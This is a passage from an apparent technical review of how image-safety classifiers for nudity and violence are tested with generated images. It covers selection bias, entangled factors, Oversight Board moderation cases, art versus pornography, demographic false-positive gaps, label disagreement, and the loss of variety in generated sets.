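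The loss also leaves very little data. With 17 originals split between two categories, at least one category has eight or fewer. Changing one classification in that category moves the detection rate by 12.5 points or more. If a classifier missed three of eight painted images, its true miss rate could be from about 9% to 76%. Counting all 153 variations doesn't help much, because they are nine versions of each of the same 17 pictures. The experiment can show that style and layout matter, but it is too small to measure how much.

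The surviving images are probably not typical either. Content that is still recognisable after heavy repainting is likely to be large and obvious, such as a nude figure in the middle of the frame. When small details decide whether a picture is unsafe, repainting would remove them first, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

Two features of the set-up also make the drop harder to interpret. All 40 originals were images the classifiers had flagged correctly, so detection started at 100% and could only fall. Some may have scored barely above the threshold, so almost any alteration could have pushed them below it. A reconstruction control like the one in *LANCE* would have measured this effect, and the weakest painting strength is close to such a control. The pictures in the grids also get smaller as their number grows, so a classifier may miss violence in a 4 × 4 grid because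 of the layout or because the pictures are too small.

Qu and colleagues label unsafe content as unsafe in any medium, including oil paintings, but acknowledge that this is debatable. An operator that permits nudity in paintings would consider some of the "misses" correct.

### Failures that carry over to other models, and to photographs

A failure on generated images matters for a photograph classifier only if it also happens on photographs. ImageNet-D's main result is not strong evidence that failures carry over to photographs, although it appears to be.

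Zhang and colleagues generated a pool of images, kept only those that four chosen models all got wrong, and then had people check that the images showed the intended object. The final set has 4,835 images, and accuracy on it is up to 60 points lower than on ImageNet. Before this selection, a large version of CLIP had scored between 94% and 96% on the pool, compared with 74.6% on ImageNet's photographs. Part of that gap may exist because the two sets cover different classes. Still, typical generated images were apparently easier than photographs, even with the odd backgrounds, so the selection is what made the test hard.

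The researchers provide the evidence for this themselves. They applied the same selection to ImageNet's own images and tested three models that had played no part in it:

| Model | All of ImageNet | ImageNet images the chosen models got wrong | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 are vision-language models and only had to choose between the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, so guessing would score 50%. All three models did even worse on the selected ImageNet images than on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that hard generated images carry over to new models about as well as hard natural ones. Testers can therefore find a new classifier's weak spots with images that older ones got wrong, but this doesn't mean that the classifier will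 fail on a photograph of the same scene.

Their closest evidence on photographs comes from fine-tuning a small network with extra generated images that the four models had classified correctly. The network's accuracy on ObjectNet's real photographs rose from 21.5% to 26.1%, while extra ImageNet images raised it to 24.8%. The variety in the generated images therefore helped the network classify photographs. This is encouraging, but it is evidence about the collection as a whole, not about any particular failure.

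If a safety benchmark were selected the same way, keeping only the unsafe images that current classifiers miss, its recall figures would be too low to use as estimates. Cleaning a set with a detector has the opposite effect and makes classifiers look too good. The selected images would still be useful for finding weaknesses.

### Plates in the grass

Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, give a clear example of a controlled test that attributes errors to the wrong factor. They used Stable Diffusion to generate images of plates in grass and tested how well a classifier trained on ImageNet recognised the plates. It got only 2% of the images right.

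The errors came mostly from the plates being empty, not from the grass. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, but almost all the plates that Stable Diffusion generated were empty, with or without grass. To separate the two factors, Vendrow and colleagues used textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for the generator from a set of example images, in this case ImageNet's own photographs of plates. With this word in the prompt, the generated plates looked much more like those in ImageNet. Accuracy was then 90% without grass and 75% with it. When the researchers prompted for empty plates instead, accuracy fell to 6%.

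Grass therefore lowered the classifier's score by 15 points, and empty plates lowered it by 84. A developer who relied on the first test would have collected pictures of plates on lawns. If those plates had food on them, the pictures would have done little to fix the classifier's main weakness, which was empty plates.

Collecting photographs from the web can go wrong in the same way. When Vendrow and colleagues searched Bing for plates with utensils, the results were also almost exclusively empty plates. A generator that learned from web images probably reproduces many of the associations in them. This problem is called *entanglement*, which means that changing one factor also changes another. People are more likely to overlook it in generated images than in scraped photographs, because the prompt gives the impression that only one thing has changed.

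### Unrequested nudity

In image safety, the factor that changes unintentionally may be the one the classifier is supposed to detect. In *Fake it till you make it*, Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate training images for 100 ordinary ImageNet classes. They switched off its safety filter to study the model as it was. Prompts for "sarong", a wrapped skirt, produced a few images with partial nudity, and adding the word's dictionary definition made this worse. Prompts for "ski mask" also produced nudity with certain backgrounds. The researchers call these minor issues in two of the 100 classes, but add that all the Stable Diffusion models they tested were highly susceptible to generating such content.

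Even a small amount can ruin a comparison. Imagine a test of whether a nudity classifier raises more false alarms for some garments than for others. Say the classifier flags 2% of pictures of clothed people and 90% of pictures with nudity, whatever the garment is. The researcher generates people in ordinary skirts and people in sarongs, and labels all the images safe because the prompts are harmless. If no skirt images contain nudity but a share *q* of the sarong images do, the classifier flags

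(1 − *q*) × 2% + *q* × 90%

of the sarong images. With *q* at 10%, that is 10.8%, more than five times the rate for skirts. The researcher would report that the classifier is biased against a garment worn mainly in particular cultures. In fact it has no such bias in this example, and most of the supposed false alarms are correct detections.

In the ski mask images, nudity appeared only with certain backgrounds, so a researcher who kept the mask constant and varied the background would wrongly conclude that the classifier is sensitive to the background.

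People in generated images can also change in less obvious ways. In *LANCE*, an edit from "woman" to "lifeguard" also changed the person's apparent gender and made the body muscular, and an edit from "people" to "athletes" changed their apparent race. A classifier that reacts to muscularity or skin tone would then seem to react to occupation.

### Which checks detect entanglement

Labelling every image by hand would catch the sarongs, because the unrequested change makes the label wrong. It wouldn't catch the empty plates, because an empty plate is still a plate, so the conclusion of that test was wrong even though every label was correct. Somebody therefore has to check both the labels and whether anything else has changed.

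The simplest way to check that only the chosen feature changed is to ask people. Prabhu and colleagues had raters judge separately whether the label still held and whether all the changes served the requested edit. The edits scored 4.5 out of 5 on the second question. This works well for pairs because raters can compare the two versions side by side. It works less well for images generated from scratch, which have no original for comparison, and a rater who sees only empty plates has no reason to find them odd. For these images, it helps to draw a random sample from each group and from the photographs the classifier is meant for, then record the same features for all of them. For a nudity classifier, these might include the amount of visible skin, the number of people, their apparent age and gender, the pose, and how close the camera is. Any feature other than the chosen one that differs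 between the groups could be the real cause of a difference in the classifier's results.

The next step is to vary the suspected factor on its own, as Vendrow and colleagues did with the empty plates. A full test has four groups (food and grass, food without grass, grass without food, and neither) and shows how much each factor contributes and whether the two interact. If the generator can't reliably produce one of these groups, that is a warning. Sariyildiz and colleagues found that when a prompt specified a background, some images didn't contain the main object at all.

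Automatic filters can reduce the work. *LANCE* compares the change in CLIP's feature vectors between the two images with the change between the two captions, and discards an edit if the changes aren't in roughly the same direction. This removes many failed edits, but it may also discard some images that a CLIP-based classifier would misclassify, so human checks are safer when testing such a classifier.

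Repeating the test with a second generator takes little effort, and a result that disappears was probably an artifact of the first generator. If the result persists, both generators may still have learned the same pattern from similar web images. The most convincing check is a small number of real photographs that differ only in the suspected factor. Vendrow and colleagues used real photos of a plate to confirm their diagnosis. Photographing a plate on a lawn takes an afternoon, but photographing nudity requires consenting adults, and nobody can stage real serious violence. For much unsafe content, researchers can therefore run this check only with safe images, such as photographs of swimwear, wrestling or stage blood.

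## What in a real photograph decides whether it is unsafe?

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture containing eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, with a title in Portuguese and a short description under each photograph. Five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples, and in the other three the nipple was out of shot or behind a hand. A classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post. Instagram's owner, Facebook, banned uncovered female nipples but made an exception for breast cancer awareness, so the removal broke the company's own rules.

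The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* overturned Facebook's decision in this case in January 2021. The Board, which reviews Facebook's moderation decisions, found that the automated system had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" at the top of the picture. Facebook had already restored the post in December, after the October awareness campaign was over.

The classifier correctly detected nudity in the picture, but this didn't settle whether the picture was allowed. *Semantic complexity* refers to the ways an image's safety depends on its meaning rather than on single visible features. This post has most of them. Its purpose was medical, which the text in the image stated and the pink colour signalled to anyone who knew Brazil's Pink October campaign. A hand or the edge of the frame determined whether each photograph showed what the rule prohibits. The eight photographs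 were combined in one image, so each was small and a single label had to cover them all. Relations between people can also determine whether an image is unsafe, but they weren't a factor in this post.

### Purpose and setting

The training data in *A Multimodal CNN-based Tool to Censure Inappropriate Video Scenes* (2019) include 80 videos of gallbladder surgery labelled as appropriate, although exposed injuries are otherwise labelled as inappropriate. A classifier can learn to recognise an operating theatre, but the same picture of surgery can appear in a lecture or on a site that collects shocking images, and its purpose can't be determined from the picture alone.

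Art is the best-studied case. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, tested three classifiers that were publicly available in September 2023: NudeNet, OpenNSFW2 (a version of Yahoo's classifier) and Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble. They obtained 143 contemporary artworks showing nudity that online platforms had removed between 2016 and 2023. The works were by nearly 80 artists and came through Don't Delete Art, a group that campaigns against such removals. For comparison, the researchers used 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt and 3,043 images from pornographic Reddit forums. They counted all the art as safe and all the Reddit images as unsafe.

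| Classifier | Removed art, flagged | WikiArt nudes, flagged | Pornography, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |
| CLIP with ten phrases | 15.3% | 2.1% | 82.8% |

Private Detector flagged the least art of the first three, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so it was mostly more permissive rather than better at recognising art. Platforms had already removed all 143 works, which makes them harder to classify than typical art. The classifiers still rarely agreed on which works were unsafe. All three flagged only 5 and all three passed 55, so they disagreed on the other 83.

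Riccio and colleagues then trained the three classifiers further on WikiArt nudes and Reddit images. All three improved to above 95% accuracy on new images from these two sources, but they passed only about 60% of the removed art. Private Detector had passed 78.5% of it before the extra training. A likely explanation is that the classifiers learned to tell paintings from photographs, since WikiArt consists largely of paintings, while about two-thirds of the removed works are photographs or photorealistic drawings. A test set whose only safe nudes were paintings would not have revealed this problem.

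A test of CLIP suggests that pictures contain more useful information for telling art from pornography than the three classifiers extracted, although the researchers who ran it conclude that visual information may not be enough. They compared each image's CLIP features with those of five phrases describing artistic nudity and five describing pornography, and gave the image the label of the closer phrases. Because the phrases were the same for every image, any difference in CLIP's answers came from the pictures. CLIP did better than Private Detector on both art and pornography. It flagged less of both than NudeNet did, but raising NudeNet's threshold might have had a similar effect.

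Most of the Reddit images that CLIP wrongly classified as safe showed female models in refined poses and lighting, and none showed intercourse. CLIP seems to have treated polished photographs as art. These errors show the limits of guessing a photograph's purpose from its style.

### Relations between people

A photograph of one man pinning another to the ground may show either an assault or a wrestling match. The difference is whether both men agreed to it, and in a still image the only clues may be a referee or the men's clothes.

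*Advancing Content Moderation* (AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested five vision-language models on sequences of stills from 800 real videos. Half the videos showed fights or other violence, and half showed normal activities, including sport. GPT-4o caught 99.75% of the violent videos but flagged 12.25% of the normal ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 4.5% of the violent videos and flagged 4.5% of the normal ones. The paper doesn't break down the false alarms by activity, so it isn't clear how many involved sport.

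They also tested single images. Llama-3.2, the weakest model on the videos, correctly labelled 98.6% of 350 pictures of bloodshed and injury, but only 45.2% of pictures of child abuse, where the harm often depends on what an adult is doing to a child. GPT-4o's figures were 92.9% and 81.8%, respectively. The published percentages imply there were only 126 child abuse pictures, and the two sets differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that relations between people are harder to recognise than blood.

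Some relations, such as consent to sharing, aren't visible in the image. Someone may willingly post a nude photograph of themselves, or a former partner may post the same photograph without permission. A classifier that has only the pixels can't distinguish these cases, and a test set can't measure whether it does. Facebook says it restricts nudity in general partly to prevent non-consensual sharing.

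### Custom, partial exposure and printed bodies

In July 2024, an Instagram user posted an image of two bare-breasted Himba women from Namibia in traditional dress. An automated nudity classifier removed it, and a human reviewer upheld the removal on appeal. The image was one of four cases in the Oversight Board's *Ban on Showing Indigenous Nudity Disproportionately Limits Expression*. This dress has no sexual meaning for the Himba, but a classifier trained mainly on pictures of people from other cultures may learn that bare breasts are nearly always sexual.

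Partial exposure is difficult to classify because a small patch of the image can decide the label. If a rule depends on whether a nipple is covered, the rest of the picture looks the same either way. The Sun Malaysia reported in *Meta says reviewing call to make adult nudity policies more inclusive* that Meta once removed two Instagram posts showing transgender and non-binary people with bare chests, although neither post broke its nudity rules. An accidental exposure in a crowded photograph may cover an even smaller area. One remedy is to train a classifier on the location of the decisive detail as well as on the label. For *Pornographic Image Recognition via Weighted Multiple Instance Learning* (2019), annotators drew boxes around the explicit content in 33,000 pornographic images.

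A picture can also contain another picture. In *Exploring the Robustness of AI-Driven Tools in Digital Forensics*, Sanna, Regano and colleagues (2024) tested Magnet AI, a tool that helps investigators sort the images on seized devices, on 50 images from Google of T-shirts and dresses printed with naked bodies. Magnet AI flagged more of them than the researchers had expected, including some that a person would easily recognise as ordinary clothes with a drawing on them. The researchers suspect that the tool measures the amount of visible skin, but its maker doesn't publish how it works.

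It is unclear whether a classifier should flag these clothes. Some of the dresses showed such a realistic body that the researchers expected the tool to flag all of them, and they say a perfect classifier would flag every image in all four groups. Yet they also treat the flagged T-shirts as mistakes. They report that NudeNet identified all the images correctly, which could mean that it flagged the clothes or that it passed them. An investigator who wants to miss nothing might accept these flags, but an online clothes shop would not.

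### Hard negatives that a designer can list

Researchers have deliberately collected difficult safe images since long before image generators existed. *Content-Based Filtering for Video Sharing Social Networks* (2011) describes a collection of 800 videos now usually called Pornography-800. Half of the videos are pornographic. Of the 400 safe videos, 200 were selected at random and labelled "easy". The researchers found the other 200, labelled "difficult", by searching for words such as "beach", "wrestling" and "swimming", because they knew that the amount of bare skin in such videos would challenge their detector.

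Many experiments use 16,727 still frames from these videos, 10,340 of them from the safe half. The difficult videos make up half of the safe videos but only about a third of the safe frames, because they have fewer shots than the easy ones. Researchers should report false positive rates separately for easy and difficult videos, because a combined rate depends on how many frames happen to come from each group.

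The pornographic videos came from sites that host nothing else, which the researchers describe as "solving, in a way, the matter of purpose". This makes labeling easy, and Riccio and colleagues did much the same with Reddit. But the label describes the video's source, and many frames in a pornographic video are harmless. For the larger Pornography-2k collection, with 1,000 pornographic and 1,000 other videos, *Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022) describes keeping only the middle 80% of each video to reduce this problem, though a conversation in the middle would still have the wrong label.

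A test designer can list difficult cases such as beaches, wrestling and surgery in advance and prompt an image generator for each one. Printed clothes can be on the list too, but someone has to think of them first.

### Errors that nobody listed

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, found less predictable difficulties when they ran three classifiers on ordinary photographs. The classifiers were InceptionV3, a standard image-recognition network trained on scraped images; LAION's CLIP-based classifier; and Stable Diffusion's safety checker. The photographs came from Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web images, and from Microsoft COCO. Annotators in earlier projects had recorded the perceived gender, skin tone and, for the Google images, age of the people shown. The researchers treated all the photographs as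 safe, so they counted every flag as a false positive.

| People in the photographs | InceptionV3 | LAION's classifier | Stable Diffusion's checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (Google) | 1.2% | 18.5% | 5.5% |
| Men (Google) | 0.2% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Women (COCO) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| Men (COCO) | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Lighter skin (Google) | 0.7% | 8.4% | 5.2% |
| Darker skin (Google) | 0.1% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
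| Aged 0–14 (Google) | 1.1% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Aged 15–29 (Google) | 0.9% | 12.3% | 6.8% |
| Aged 30–64 (Google) | 0.4% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Aged 65 or over (Google) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.8% |

LAION's classifier flagged photographs of women 28 times as often as photographs of men in the Google collection. Some of this difference may come from the pictures rather than the classifier. Google collected them automatically, so a few may be suggestive, and the women may have been wearing less than the men. But Leu and colleagues looked at the flagged photographs and found that most of the women were playing sport, eating or posing for the camera. In COCO's everyday scenes, the classifier still flagged women more than six times as often as men. A generated set of matched pairs could show how much of the difference is due to clothing.

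The evidence on skin tone and age is weaker. The Google images include about eight times as many photographs of people with lighter skin as of people with darker skin, and the 0.1% for darker skin represents a single photograph. According to the paper's text, LAION's classifier is one of the two that flagged children most often. But in the paper's table, the source of the figures above, this classifier flagged people aged 15 to 29 ten times as often as children. Many of the flagged children were babies without clothes or in nappies.

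To find out what had triggered the flags, the researchers computed which parts of an image most influenced each classifier's score. For LAION's classifier, it was usually the face, mostly women's. In one photograph, it was a woman's face even though the man next to her was showing far more skin. The InceptionV3 network often flagged people eating, and also hands. Stable Diffusion's checker flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts. Someone listing hard negatives for a nudity classifier would probably include swimwear but wouldn't think of some of these triggers, such as doughnuts.

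Newer models do better on ordinary photographs. AlDahoul and colleagues tested seven models available in late 2024 on 400 photographs of naked people and 400 normal photographs of people. The models flagged between 0% and 4.5% of the normal photographs, and four flagged none. This set is much smaller and uses different photographs, so the result doesn't show whether the gap between women and men has closed. The figures for art are also about three years old and may not hold for current vision-language models.

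Fixing a known error doesn't necessarily fix similar ones. After the Brazilian case, Meta improved its detection of breast cancer text in images and deployed the change in July 2021. In 30 days of early 2023, the change sent 2,500 posts to human reviewers that Meta's systems would otherwise have removed, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025). The change and a new image classifier for health content together sent 3,500 posts to reviewers in 30 days, according to the Oversight Board's *Educational posts about ovulation* (2024). Both figures include any posts that the reviewers then removed.

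In May 2025, the Oversight Board (2025) published another fifteen cases of breast cancer posts that Meta had wrongly removed. According to Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle*, they included drawings of symptoms, mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos. Fifteen appeals can't be used to estimate the error rate, but they show that "breast cancer awareness" covers very different pictures. A designer who added only photographs of symptoms to a test set would have missed most of them.

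Finding errors that nobody has listed requires looking at a random sample. The Oversight Board has urged Meta to keep auditing a statistically representative sample of its automated removals. For finding wrongly flagged images, sampling removals is much more efficient than sampling uploads. Suppose one upload in a thousand is a safe image of a type nobody has thought of, and the classifier wrongly flags half of these images. A random sample of about 3,000 uploads has a 95% chance of including at least one image of this type. Now suppose the classifier also flags 2% of all other safe uploads and catches 90% of the unsafe ones, which make up 1% of uploads. The unexpected type then makes up about 1.7% of removals, so a sample of about 175 removed images gives the same 95% chance. Sampling removals can't find unsafe images that the classifier missed, because those were never removed.

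### Separating disputed labels from mistakes

Some critics blame the policy itself in cases like these. Monteiro, Martins and colleagues (2021), in *InternetLab's comment on Oversight Board case 2020-004-IG-UA*, argued that the removal of the breast cancer post was a sign that Facebook's policy of removing nudity by default was failing, not an isolated incident. Annotators also disagree about some images, as the eight people in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' study did about hate symbols. If people can't agree on the right answer, it makes little sense to call the classifier's answer wrong.

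This objection applies to only some of the errors. In the breast cancer case, Facebook's rule allowed the picture, and both Facebook and the Board said so. Facebook could have avoided the error by permitting all nudity, but that would not have made the classifier able to apply the existing rule. For the Himba image, *Images of partially nude indigenous woman* quotes a Meta rule with exceptions for breastfeeding, mastectomy, medical and health contexts and protest, but none for traditional dress. The classifier and the human reviewer both reached the result that this rule required. Counting the removal as a false positive would treat Meta's choice of rule as a classifier error.

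In AlDahoul and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's moderation model missed 33% of the photographs of naked people but only 7% of the pornographic cartoons. Differing rules may also explain part of this result, because the model has a category for sexual content but none for nudity. They can't explain all of it, though, because the model also missed 33% of the pornographic sketches.

Testers can separate these problems by asking annotators what the image shows, such as whether a nipple is uncovered or whether the text mentions cancer, and then asking whether the written policy permits it. If the annotators agree on what the image shows but disagree on whether it is permitted, the policy is unclear, and the tester can score the classifier once under each reading. If they disagree on what the image shows, a clearer policy won't help much.

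Keeping each person's vote, not just the majority's label, also helps. Suppose five people label 200 photographs and all agree on 140 of them. The classifier differs from the majority on 10 of these 140 and on 30 of the 60 disputed ones. Its accuracy is 80% on the whole set, but 93% on the photographs everyone agreed on. To judge how well it does on the disputed photographs, the tester can have a sixth person label them. If that person differs from the majority on 20 of the 60, the classifier is doing worse than a person there, but a person would still have two-thirds as many disagreements with the majority.

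The art study has no such votes. Riccio and colleagues treat all art as safe, acknowledge that any line between safe and unsafe is an over-simplification, and suggest comparing the classifiers with human judgements in future work. One can still calculate how much the assumption that all art is safe matters. Suppose reviewers would consider one in five of the 143 removed works unsafe. If NudeNet flagged all of those, its false positive rate on the rest would be (34.7 − 20)/80, or 18%. If it flagged none, the rate would be 34.7/80, or 43%. Both rates are high, so NudeNet's poor result on this art does not depend on the researchers' strict definition. But the true rate is too uncertain to compare NudeNet closely with another classifier.

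A dataset can also give borderline images their own class. *Sensitive Image Classification by Vision Transformers* (2024) describes a collection with three classes (pornographic, "porn-indicative" and neutral) and a second version without the middle class. Testing on both versions shows how much of a classifier's error comes from borderline images. Scores will usually be higher on the version without them, which makes those scores too optimistic for a platform that receives borderline images every day.

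## Why do generated test sets miss some kinds of real image?

A generated test set can miss a kind of image for several reasons. Perhaps nobody wrote a prompt for it. The generator may have been unable to produce it, or may have produced a more ordinary version instead, or a filter may have deleted the result. Newer generators have fixed some of these problems, most clearly in rendering text, but with short prompts they produce less varied images than some models from 2022.

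### What nobody requested

If a test designer doesn't think of T-shirts printed with naked bodies, no prompt will mention them, and making ten times as many images from the same prompts won't add them. The number of prompts is also a poor guide to coverage. *On Synthetic Texture Datasets* describes 96,768 prompts made by combining short lists of words for texture, colour, style and layout, but they cover only 56 textures.

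One remedy is to take the list from a dictionary, which covers more things than most designers would think of. Stöckl (2022), in *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion*, used WordNet, which arranges concepts in a hierarchy. He collected 26,204 nouns more specific than "object" and used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate ten images from each noun's definition. But whether a photograph is safe often depends on the event it shows and why somebody took it. This branch of WordNet leaves out events, such as an assault or a wrestling match, and a noun doesn't indicate why somebody took a picture.

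Even when a concept is on the list, the generated images may not show it. Stöckl could check the images for 861 of the concepts using an image-recognition network that correctly classifies 88.55% of real ImageNet photographs. On average, the network recognised only about four of the ten images per concept, and for 27% of the concepts it recognised none. The definitions used as prompts may be partly responsible, since the definition of "dog", for example, doesn't contain the word "dog". Current generators would probably do better.

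Unfamiliar words cause a related problem. Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that the image generator Midjourney can produce closely similar images for unrelated prompts, for instance when the prompts contain unfamiliar terms. They confirmed the pattern by analysing more than 750,000 images. If a designer added a little-known ritual or garment to a prompt list, the generator might return one of these default images instead, leaving the test set without a subject that the list includes.

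Language models have made it easy to produce long lists of concepts, such as the 350 behind Wukong-Demons. This reduces the problem, but a test set still misses any concept that the designer doesn't think of and the model doesn't generate.

### What the prompt leaves open

Even a long prompt leaves most of a picture unspecified, including the lighting, the camera position and the background. The generator fills in the rest, mostly with what is typical.

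Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, measured this for 30 everyday objects. They wrote pairs of prompts, one that leaves an attribute open ("a table in a living room") and one that specifies it ("a metal table in a living room"). A vision-language model then scored how clearly each image showed each possible attribute. For an attribute *a*, such as "wooden", they computed

*S*(*a*) = (mean score for *a*) − (mean score for the alternatives to *a*).

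A value near zero means that *a* appears about as often as its alternatives, and a large positive value means that it dominates. When the prompts didn't specify the attribute, all four generators tested mostly drew passenger planes, wooden tables and perched birds. At least some of the generators could draw military planes, glass tables or flying birds when the prompts specified them, so these images were missing only because the prompts had left them out.

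Generating mostly wooden tables isn't obviously a fault, because most photographed tables may well be wooden. A test set should match the proportions in the target population rather than show every material equally often. Flying birds are a clearer case, since they were fairly common in one generator's training images but rare in its output. Teotia and colleagues left people out of the study, so it is only indirectly relevant to nudity or violence.

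Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, looked for missing variety in a different way. They trained classifiers only on generated images and tested them on photographs. If the generated images of a class leave out many of the ways it looks in photographs, the classifier can't learn them and will fail on those photographs. The researchers used 200 ImageNet classes, 500 images per class, and thirteen generators. These are the results for six of them when the prompt was just the name of the class:

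| Source of training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| SDXL (2023) | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina Image 2.0 (2025) | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |
| Real photographs | 73.0% | – |

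The newest generator is by far the worst, although the decline isn't steady. Its images are very easy to tell apart, and a classifier trained on them learns little about photographs. Adamkiewicz and colleagues observed that newer models tend to put the object in the centre, clearly visible, with a plain or blurred background. They also measured *coverage*, the share of real images with at least one generated image nearby in CLIP's feature space. Classifiers trained on sets with higher coverage did better on photographs.

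Some of the decline comes from rendering, since the generated images also have less realistic fine texture. One possible cause is the component that compresses images before the generator works on them. But training on real photographs passed through this component lowered accuracy by only about three points, so compression explains little of Qwen-Image's 63-point gap.

Coverage rose sharply when the researchers replaced class names with longer prompts, using a language model to describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences. The gain was largest for the generators that had done badly with class names. These generators follow prompts closely, so much of the variety in their images has to come from the prompts. For the same number of images, they also gave better results with many different captions than with several images per caption.

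Captioning real unsafe photographs, however, requires someone to keep a collection of them, and avoiding such a collection was one of the main reasons to generate the images.

### Guidance

Variety also depends on a setting called *guidance*. A diffusion model, the most common kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step it makes one prediction using the prompt and one without it, and combines them:

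prediction used = prediction without prompt + *w* × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt).

When the weight *w* is 1, only the prediction that uses the prompt affects the image, and researchers call this setting unguided. A higher *w* exaggerates the prompt's effect on the prediction, so the images match the prompt better but become more alike.

A rough model shows why guidance makes unusual images rarer. A guidance scale of *w* approximately multiplies the probability of each image by *q*^(*w* − 1), where *q* measures how strongly the image suggests the prompt. Suppose that without guidance 70% of the images for a prompt are typical and 30% are unusual, and that the typical ones suggest the prompt three times as strongly. With *w* = 2, the share of unusual images drops to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3), or 12.5%. With *w* = 7.5, it drops to about one in 3,000. Real generators follow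 this model only loosely, so the example indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

Stöckl used a guidance weight of 7.5, and so did Teotia and colleagues in their main tests. When Teotia and colleagues raised the weight from 2 to 7.5 on one generator, its score for balance between attributes fell from 0.839 to 0.802, while its score for drawing an attribute on request rose from 0.261 to 0.315. A designer who lowers guidance to get more variety will therefore also get more images that don't show what the prompt asked for. That is acceptable if people label the images by looking at them, but it makes labels based on prompts even less reliable.

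Low guidance alone isn't enough. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used a guidance weight of only 2, and the newer generators still did badly. Those run in four steps were among the worst. Developers make these fast generators by *distillation*, which trains a model to reproduce in a few steps what a slower base model does in many.

*Fast and Useful* (Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of the accuracy lost by training classifiers on images from fast generators can be recovered. A classifier trained on images from FLUX.2-klein, a recent fast generator, reached 17.1% accuracy on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The researchers then trained a small add-on for the generator's first step to imitate the unguided base model. This raised accuracy to 43.8% and kept generation fast. When they varied only the base model's guidance, accuracy was 43.2% with no guidance and 20.1%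 with a guidance weight of 4. Strong guidance in the early steps therefore seems to cause most of this loss.

Generating 1,281 images per class instead of 100 hardly helped the original FLUX.2-klein, but it did help the adapted version. These results all come from ordinary ImageNet classes, and the add-on might help less with content that the generator rarely saw in training.

### Unsafe images missing from the training data

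Developers often remove unsafe images before they train a generator. *No Safe Dose* measured the effect by training the same generator several times with different shares of unsafe images in the training data. The researchers ran 10,000 prompts through each version, 9,000 of them aimed at unsafe content, and classified the resulting images with LlavaGuard. The table gives the share of all generated images that LlavaGuard flagged.

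| Flagged as | No unsafe training images | 1.2% unsafe | 5% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.06% |
| Sexual content | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.70% |
| Violence | 4.98% | 5.47% | 6.42% |
| Hate | 0.57% | 0.45% | 0.99% |
| Self-harm | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.82% |
| All nine categories | 16.6% | 20.6% | 25.5% |

Removing the unsafe images, which made up 1.2% of the original training data, cut flagged nudity by 40% but flagged violence by only 9%. A test set from the filtered generator would therefore contain less nudity relative to violence, even with the same prompts. A designer can generate more nude images to compensate, but if the model was trained on few nude bodies, the extra images may all be variations on the same few poses. The flag rates don't measure this. The lower realism that Giakoumoglou and colleagues found for harmful prompts may have a similar cause.

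The 16.6% that remains after filtering is harder to interpret. The researchers attribute much of it to the text encoder, the component that turns the prompt into numbers. Swapping it for one trained to unlearn unsafe associations lowered the figure to 9.6%. LlavaGuard, which was used to filter the training images, probably also missed some unsafe ones. All the training images came from other generators, so filtering photographs could have a different effect.

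Filtering can remove safe images too. In Leu and colleagues' audit, LAION's classifier flagged photographs of women far more often than photographs of men. Filtering training data with that classifier at the same threshold would discard many ordinary photographs of women, including some of the hard negatives that a nudity test needs.

This limit has eased for some content. *No Safe Dose* compared open generators from 2022 to 2026 and found that newer ones produce more flagged images. Self-harm rose considerably, while nudity stayed fairly level. The paper suggests that most large providers filter nudity out of their training data and focus less on other harms, though better prompt-following could also raise the rates.

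### Images that a filter deletes

Some generators also check each finished image and withhold it if it looks unsafe. Stable Diffusion's filter replaces it with a black picture. Stöckl got 4,620 black pictures out of 262,040 (1.76%). The filter blocked some images of a "system clock" but let some sexual content through.

An average loss of 1.76% can hide much larger losses for particular content. In the texture project, the same kind of filter flagged up to 60% of the first images, although the researchers found nothing explicit in them. Nearly every prompt with the word "paisley" had at least one flagged image among its five. Flagged images tended to be smoother and more muted in colour. The researchers generated replacements until every prompt had five unflagged images, so the finished dataset has the planned number of images but probably too few smooth, muted ones.

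Suppose medical pictures make up 2% of a planned test set, and a filter deletes 60% of them and 1.76% of everything else. The set shrinks by less than 3%, which a designer might not notice, but the share of medical pictures falls from 2% to 0.8%.

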